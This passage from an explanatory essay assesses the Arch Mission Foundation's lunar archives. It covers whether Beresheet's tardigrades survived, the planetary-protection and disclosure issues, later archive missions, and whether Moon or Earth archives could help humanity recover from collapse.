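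At first sight it also rules out survival on Beresheet, since 950 metres per second is above the fatal speed. But the speed that matters may be the much lower vertical one. Traspas and Burchell estimated pressures by treating each impact as a collision between two flat surfaces. For each material, the pressure is

P = ρ(C + Su)u

where ρ is the density, u is the change in the material's speed as the shock passes, and C and S are constants measured for that material. The two materials must reach the same pressure where they touch. With their constants for aluminium hitting sand, a reasonable stand-in for a lander hitting lunar soil, the formula gives about 3.2 GPa at 950 metres per second but only 0.3 GPa at 134.

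The first figure is almost three times the pressure that killed every animal, and the second is well inside the range where all of them lived. Traspas and Burchell use the vertical part of the speed when they discuss rocks from Earth landing on the Moon, because it determines the peak pressure. By the same reasoning, the tardigrades could have survived Beresheet's first contact with the ground. But the wreckage was still moving sideways at up to 950 metres per second, and the shock could have been fatal in any piece that hit a boulder or a crater wall head-on. The gun experiments therefore suggest that the crash was survivable in principle, but they don't support calling the chances of survival "extremely high".

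The years since the crash have probably been worse for the animals than the crash itself. In 2007 the European Space Agency exposed tardigrades to open space for about ten days, and some revived. The Beresheet animals have been on the Moon for more than seven years, or over 90 lunar days, each with about two weeks of sunlight that can heat the surface above 100 °C. In laboratories, tardigrades have survived such temperatures only for much shorter periods. The animals are probably dead unless the disc came to rest in shade or under soil.

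### Permission and planetary protection

Planetary protection is the set of rules and norms against carrying living matter between worlds in ways that could harm science or life. Scientists could mistake stray organisms for alien life, or the organisms could damage any ecosystem already there.

Spivack's main defence, which he gave to AFP, was that tardigrades could exist on the Moon only in suspended animation, as Universe Today's *Hardy Tardigrades on Board Israel's Beresheet Lander Probably Survived the Crash* reported. They need water to become active. Kaczmarek agreed that they "cannot colonize the moon". This seems right, and the risk that they would spread there was essentially zero.

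Others pointed out that the Moon was already contaminated. The Apollo astronauts left about 100 bags of faeces there, according to Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon*. It also argues that asteroid impacts on Earth have been throwing rocks, and perhaps dried-out tardigrades, onto the Moon for billions of years. The gun experiments make it less likely, but not impossible, that any arrived alive. Rocks from Earth hit the Moon at an average vertical speed of about 1,300 metres per second, which is fatal, but 29% hit at less than 500. Any tardigrades aboard would also have had to survive the blast that launched the rocks from Earth.

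That history gives scientists a reason to care about a lifeless Moon. If it has preserved fragments of early life from Earth, researchers will want to be sure that any biological traces they find are old. A small package of modern cells at a recorded site is unlikely to mislead them. Scattered wreckage is harder to account for, and researchers could allow for the samples only if someone had told them about them. The Scientific American article still concludes that "we should step very carefully".

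Secrecy was the more serious problem, because regulators cannot supervise cargo they do not know about. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and to authorize and continually supervise what their private organizations do in space. Spivack has called himself a "space pirate" over the episode, which suggests he knew he had gone around the usual process. Modern Diplomacy's *Israel and the moon effect* (2022) lists a US investigation into suspected lunar pollution among the mission's troubles.

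Planetary protection standards did not ban sending tardigrades to the Moon, so criticism of the foundation is mostly about disclosure. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international body, publishes these standards, which most space agencies follow although they are not legally binding. In 2019 it put the Moon in its second-lowest category. A lander's operators had to document the mission and list its main organic materials, but they did not have to sterilize anything.

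The rules for most of the Moon have since loosened. In July 2020 NASA dropped most planetary protection requirements for missions away from the lunar poles and the Apollo sites. In 2021 COSPAR stopped requiring a full inventory of organic materials for most lunar landers. It kept the requirement for the polar regions and for permanently shadowed craters, where ice may preserve a chemical record of the early solar system. Beresheet's landing area falls under the looser rules. Under the treaty, governments must still supervise private missions.

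### Hawaii, Peregrine and Odysseus

In February 2021 the crew of a simulated Mars mission placed the next archive, the Lava Library, deep inside a lava tube on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, as a test for later archives on Earth. The volcano erupted the following year. In 2024 the foundation placed its first major installation on Earth, the Global Knowledge Vault, inside the Hagerbach research facility in Switzerland. Unlike the archives in space, these two can be inspected in person.

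The second Lunar Library was to be twice the size of the first. It held more than 60 million pages, along with music, film and data stored in DNA, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's *The Lunar Library II (Astrobotic, 2024)*. It launched on 8 January 2024 aboard Peregrine, a lander built by the Pittsburgh company Astrobotic. About 92 minutes after Peregrine separated from its rocket, a valve failed to close fully and helium flooded the oxidizer tank, according to Space Daily's *Astrobotic spent 19 years building lunar landers without a venture-capital war chest* (2026). The lander lost too much propellant to attempt a landing and burned up over the South Pacific ten days later. The foundation says the lander orbited the Moon before it burned up, but Peregrine never entered lunar orbit.

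Five weeks after that loss, on 22 February, the Intuitive Machines lander Odysseus reached the Moon carrying the Galactic Legacy Archive. A partner, Galactic Legacy Labs, created this archive and included part of the Lunar Library in its 16 nickel layers. The foundation says it contains "No DNA archives or tardigrades". Odysseus landed hard, as jatan.space reports, and tipped over, but it kept transmitting for several days. A nickel disc should have survived a landing that left electronics working, so this archive is the one most likely to be intact on the Moon.

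The Arch Mission Foundation's *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)* reports 41 layers of the Lunar Library at two sites on the Moon. That total combines the 16 layers on Odysseus with all 25 from Beresheet, so more than half of it depends on a disc that nobody has seen since the Beresheet lander crashed.

### Plans since 2024

The foundation lists no new archive delivered in 2025 or 2026. Its mission list still has a dataset going to the Moon's south pole "at the end of 2025" on Astrobotic's next lander, Griffin-1, but that launch was delayed. Voyager Technologies bought Astrobotic in July 2026. By mid-October, Griffin-1 had passed its tests and returned to Pittsburgh for final assembly. As of 16 November, it had not launched but was due to in late 2026, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026).

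It is also unclear how far the Griffin-1 archive belongs to the foundation. Astrobotic (2025) named Stamper Technology as its partner when it announced the archive and did not mention the Arch Mission Foundation. Stamper's chief executive, Bruce Ha, was the foundation's chief scientist in 2019, and the archive includes a stage musical of *Miracle on 34th Street* and language material from the Long Now Foundation. Astrobotic also says that Nanofiche was placed on two other landers, Blue Ghost and Resilience. Blue Ghost landed safely in March 2025 and Resilience crashed that June, but neither is on the Arch Mission Foundation's mission list.

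The list also includes a Mars Library dated 2027. Its description promises archives in Mars orbit and on the surface "in the coming decades" but names no spacecraft to carry them.

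## Would the archives help humanity recover?

A society recovering from nuclear war could not fetch a disc from the Moon until it had rockets, computers and precision metalwork, and by then it would already have regained most of the knowledge it could get from the disc. The foundation nearly conceded this problem at the start. Live Science's *The Most Interesting Thing Shot into Space This Week Wasn't a Tesla* (2018) reported that the foundation was concentrating on the humanities because it assumed anyone able to read the microscopic dots on its quartz discs "already understands our sciences".

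That remark concerned quartz, and the later nickel discs are meant for readers with simpler tools, such as a microscope. But those readers would still have to reach the Moon to use the discs there. Whether an archive could aid recovery depends on who needs it: survivors on Earth, settlers already in space, or a species that has not evolved yet.

### Survivors on Earth

The foundation's reply is to put archives on Earth as well, in caves, underwater sites and deep vaults. Spivack argues that after a catastrophe lasting years, decades or centuries, only archives made without carbon, like his, would survive long enough to help. He is wrong about those periods, because paper is carbon-based and libraries hold many books more than 500 years old. Fire and damp would destroy a lot of paper after a collapse, but practical books are spread across so many towns and countries that only a catastrophe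 close to human extinction would destroy them all.

Spivack's plans for protecting the discs would also make them harder for survivors to reach. He considers sealing them inside solid metal or rock, so that nobody can detect or retrieve them without the technology to handle them safely. A related initiative, Civilization Boxes, would use places that only an advanced society could reach. This is the wrong approach for a recovery manual, because it keeps out the people who need it most.

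Kunze is doing more to help people find his salt-mine archive, Memory of Mankind, and plans to hand out tokens with maps to the site. He chose a mine that is geologically stable, above sea level and self-sealing. In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon* (2018), Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher on global catastrophes, and David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after disasters, describe the archive's plates, which are 1 mm thick and can each hold five million characters of tiny text. Kunze and Turchin both advise the Arch Mission Foundation. The tokens may not last, and digging into a sealed mine would be hard for hungry people, but survivors in central Europe could at least walk there.

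Lewis Dartnell, another of the foundation's advisers, worked on the content instead. In *The Knowledge* (2014), he tried to select the knowledge people would need to restart a technical society, including farming, medicine, materials and basic chemistry. He looked for shortcuts, meaning useful ideas that are simple to apply but that people discovered late. One of his examples is the wheelbarrow, because people had the materials for it centuries before anyone thought of it.

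Spivack's policy of over-sharing is nearly the opposite. Someone reading one page a minute without sleep would need 57 years to finish the first Lunar Library's 30 million pages. Somebody trying to stop a cholera outbreak needs to find one page about clean water quickly. Another advantage of Dartnell's book is that shops sold it, so copies are already on shelves in many countries.

### Would knowledge be the bottleneck?

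Even a well-chosen library might not address the main obstacle, which is that written instructions leave out much of what skilled people know. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and all the successful ones had contact with people who had already built one. Those laboratories had trained physicists and good equipment, while survivors trying to make semiconductors from an archived page would have neither the training nor the factory.

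Energy is another candidate, because earlier generations used up most of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. *Shortening and enlightening dark ages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes from a list of proposals. One is to help donors buy coal mines and close them, partly because scarce fossil fuels could make it much harder to industrialize again. Another is to show that the world could quickly scale up food production in a nuclear winter. Both would preserve something that survivors could not get from an archive.

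Charcoal might replace some of the coal. Brazilian companies still smelt iron with it, though this takes a great deal of wood. Survivors could also salvage refined metal from ruined cities, which the first industrial societies couldn't do. The shortage of fossil fuels therefore makes recovery harder without ruling it out.

The number of survivors matters too. Yarrow Bouchard's *Irrecoverable collapse* (2025) challenges the assumption, often made by writers on existential risk, that humanity would eventually rebound if even 1% of people survived a disaster. Bouchard draws on recent work by economists who argue that populations do not automatically grow back and that technical progress depends on population. Bouchard defines an irrecoverable collapse as one after which population, science, technology and industry never return to their earlier levels. The philosopher Toby Ord treats this outcome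 as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, according to *Civilizational collapse*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum.

One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, more than were alive when the first cities appeared. The descendants of those early populations eventually built an industrial civilization, but that took more than 5,000 years, and they had untouched coal deposits. Recovery therefore seems more likely than not, but far from guaranteed.

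Archives could still shorten a recovery that was going to happen anyway, as the Arch Mission Foundation's *Our Vision* promises. The best case for them under longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a central moral priority, may rest on that. In an essay summarized in *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners* in November 2025, a writer called Arepo argues that a successor civilization with poorer resources would develop more slowly. It would spend longer able to destroy itself but not yet able to protect itself, so the risk of another collapse would build up. If so, information that speeds up development could reduce the total risk, provided it speeds up safeguards as well as weapons.

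Bouchard asks whether knowledge engraved in nickel or carved in stone could improve the odds of recovery. Researchers have worked on durable storage, Bouchard notes, but very little on making archives understandable to a low-tech society whose language and culture might have drifted for centuries. The foundation's Primer attempts this but is untested.

### Settlers already in space

People already living on the Moon could easily reach an archive there. The Alliance to Rescue Civilization, founded by the journalist William Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro, wanted a lunar base that would preserve the sciences and arts and whose residents could repopulate Earth after a disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that Shapiro and his colleagues hoped George W. Bush's plan to return astronauts to the Moon would provide the opportunity. Because the base would always be occupied, its residents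 could bring back skills as well as records.

Shapiro also suggested that the base could radio its data to survivors. Turchin and Denkenberger call this "a weak idea", because if radio receivers survived on Earth, people there could have stored the data too. This argument is not conclusive, since a village might have a radio but no library. Their other objection, that current transmitters could not last more than several hundred years on the Moon, matters less while people are there to repair them.

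*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes a more detailed version, with a large data store at an early lunar settlement. The store would be loaded before launch and then updated from Earth by laser. Like an aircraft's black box, it would record the events leading up to a disaster. It would not need to last for thousands of years, because residents or robots could repair and upgrade it.

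They estimate how much it would have to hold at first, and how fast each category grows:

| Category | Initial data | New data per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million books | 60 terabytes | 6.7 terabytes |
| 84.5 million journal articles | 84.5 terabytes | 4 terabytes |
| 540,000 films | 1,080 terabytes | 30 terabytes |
| Genetic information on known species | 8,700 terabytes | Not estimated |
| One month of satellite images | 750 terabytes | 9,000 terabytes |

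The total is about 10.7 petabytes (10,700 terabytes), more than 50,000 times the size of the first Lunar Library. Genetic data makes up about four fifths of it, and books and articles together less than 2%. To work out the capacity needed later, Ezell and colleagues take the data that a category holds now, q, its annual growth rate, r, and the number of years until an upgrade, d. If growth is steady, the category needs

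q × (1 + rd)

and if growth is exponential, it needs q × e^(rd). Journal articles grow at about 4.7% a year on their figures, so after ten years they would fill roughly 124 terabytes in the first case and 136 in the second. Either is small beside the genetic data.

For the updates, they assume a laser link of 622 megabits a second, which could carry about 2,450 terabytes a year. A year's new books, articles and films come to about 41 terabytes and would take about six days to send, but the satellite images would need a link nearly four times as fast. They cite a NASA demonstration as proof that 622 megabits a second is possible. That test, in 2013, reached this speed from lunar orbit to Earth, but only 20 megabits a second from Earth to lunar orbit, the direction the archive needs. The slower link would still carry about 79 terabytes a year, enough for the new books, articles and films.

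The engineering therefore looks manageable, and companies have begun to test parts of it. Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* describes a data storage unit that flew in 2024 on the Odysseus lander, which also carried the Galactic Legacy Archive.

The settlement would be the hard part, because nobody lives on the Moon yet and a base that relied on Earth for food and spare parts would not last long after deliveries stopped. Ezell and colleagues accept that recovery would depend on how self-sufficient the settlers were and whether they had spacecraft, energy and manufacturing. Turchin and Denkenberger think a colony of 10 to 100 people might offer refuge for five to ten years, but that people could survive most of the same catastrophes in shelters on Earth. They estimate that the colony would cost over $1 trillion with 2018 technology, or perhaps $10 billion if reusable rockets and robots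 made it much cheaper.

### A later species

A lunar archive makes most sense if humans die out. Turchin and Denkenberger identify two periods when a new technical civilization is most likely to appear: about 10,000 years from now if some humans survive, and about 100 million years from now if another line of animals has to evolve intelligence. They would store archives in underground bunkers on Earth for the first period and on the Moon, where the surface changes far more slowly, for the second. Complex life may have about 600 million years left on Earth, which is enough time for such a species to evolve.

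Unlike the foundation, they want the finders of their archive to bring humans back. The archive would hold DNA from hundreds of people, to avoid inbreeding, and records of human life and child-rearing, so that the new humans could recover some of their culture. They suggest a minimum of 100 gigabytes, since the text of the English Wikipedia takes about 10 and a human genome 0.7. They would put biological samples in polar craters that stay below 77 kelvin (−196 °C), where chemical decay almost stops.

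A lunar archive would also need a marker to show finders where it is. One proposal is to crash spacecraft into the Moon so that the craters form an arrow or another clearly artificial figure. One-tonne impactors could make craters 5 to 10 metres wide, but the finders would probably notice these only after they had space probes. To be visible through a telescope with a one-metre mirror, each crater would have to be about 500 metres across, which would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tonnes.

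The finders would get scientific data and a warning about what killed us in return for reviving humans. Turchin and Denkenberger call this an "acausal" deal, in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do even though the two can never communicate or enforce a bargain. They admit that the finders could take the data and leave humans extinct. The senders might learn what will kill them only days beforehand, so the paper suggests a recorder on the Moon that would save about 100 kilobytes of news a day and bury the final disc when transmissions stopped.

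The warning might still arrive late. Humans had nuclear weapons 24 years before anyone walked on the Moon, so another species that followed our path could already be in danger when it retrieved the archive. A short message readable from Earth would be more useful as a warning, but it would require the enormous craters.

The foundation's current archives are poorly suited to this reader. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that small meteorites would probably destroy any lander on the surface within about 10 million years. That is a tenth of the time they want an archive to last, and well below the low end of Spivack's range for the 2019 disc. Several metres of soil could protect digital storage for hundreds of millions of years, but the landers that carried the foundation's discs could not bury them.

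If no humans remain and nobody revives them, the archive can still give its finders science, art or a useful warning. Some people would also say that a record has value in itself. David Goodman made a related argument in an essay that shared second place in the 2025 longtermism essay competition. He argued that information that will otherwise vanish, such as the genome of a species about to die out, is worth recording because nobody can reconstruct it later. This supports collecting new records more strongly than making another copy of Wikipedia, though that copy would become just as irreplaceable if every other one disappeared.

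Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that an archive could lead to humanity's revival only if a catastrophe killed every human but spared other complex life. A new civilization would then have to evolve, or visitors would have to arrive, and either would have to find the archive intact and be willing and able to recreate humans. Turchin and Denkenberger expect even success to be worth less than saving a civilization in the first place, because the finders would already have their own. The exception would be if the archive's warning had saved the finders' civilization. A small package on somebody else's lander might cost about $1 million, but they call the chance that a single one would lead to humanity's revival "minuscule".

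### Where archives rank

Work on existential risk usually separates preventing a disaster, limiting its damage and recovering from it. In the discussion below *Irrecoverable collapse*, Bouchard asked one of the Moon paper's co-authors about the foundation's lunar archive. The reply divided the options more finely:

- **Plan A:** prevent catastrophes.
- **Plan B:** contain them, for example by stopping a nuclear war from escalating.
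- **Plan C:** keep civilization going through a very bad one.
- **Plan D:** recover if civilization collapses.
- **Plan E:** keep a refuge in case everyone else dies.
- **Plan F:** resurrect civilization.

The co-author put the archive in plan F and doubted that it was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. Bouchard agreed that data on the Moon should be the sixth priority "if not even lower". An accessible archive on Earth would rank higher, in plan D.

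An archive does nothing to prevent the catastrophe it is meant for, including one caused by AI. At most, its account of what went wrong might help later people avoid another, as Ezell and colleagues hope. Turchin and Denkenberger suspect that if a new civilization arises on Earth, the disaster that ended ours will probably have been low-tech and have happened before humans built powerful AI, so their archive is mainly for extinctions not caused by AI.

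### A worked estimate

Some invented numbers show how much the location matters for survivors. The reduction in the risk of an unrecovered collapse is the product of four factors:

| Factor (illustrative) | Moon | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collapse this century | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of no recovery without an archive | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that survivors reach and use the archive in time | 0.01% | 5% |
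| Share of failures it would then avert | 5% | 5% |
| **Reduction in risk** | **1 in 20 million** | **1 in 40,000** |

The first two factors describe the world, so they are the same wherever the archive is. The fourth is low because survivors may lack energy, skills or people rather than knowledge. Almost all the difference comes from the third, because a society that is failing to recover will not fly to the Moon but might conceivably open a marked vault in a nearby hill. The 500-fold gap is a guess, but it would be hard to close with plausible numbers unless the Moon had a self-sufficient settlement.

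If each archive cost $1 million, the Earth archive would cost $40 billion per permanent collapse averted, and the lunar archive $20 trillion. Forty billion dollars is very little in a world that produces more than $100 trillion a year. Even $20 trillion could look worthwhile to someone who valued humanity's future highly enough, so the better test is to compare the archives with other uses of the money.

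With the same numbers, cutting the chance of collapse by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%, would reduce the risk of an unrecovered collapse by 1 in 10,000. That is four times the reduction from the Earth archive and 2,000 times the reduction from the lunar one. It would also reduce the risk of collapses from which humanity would recover.
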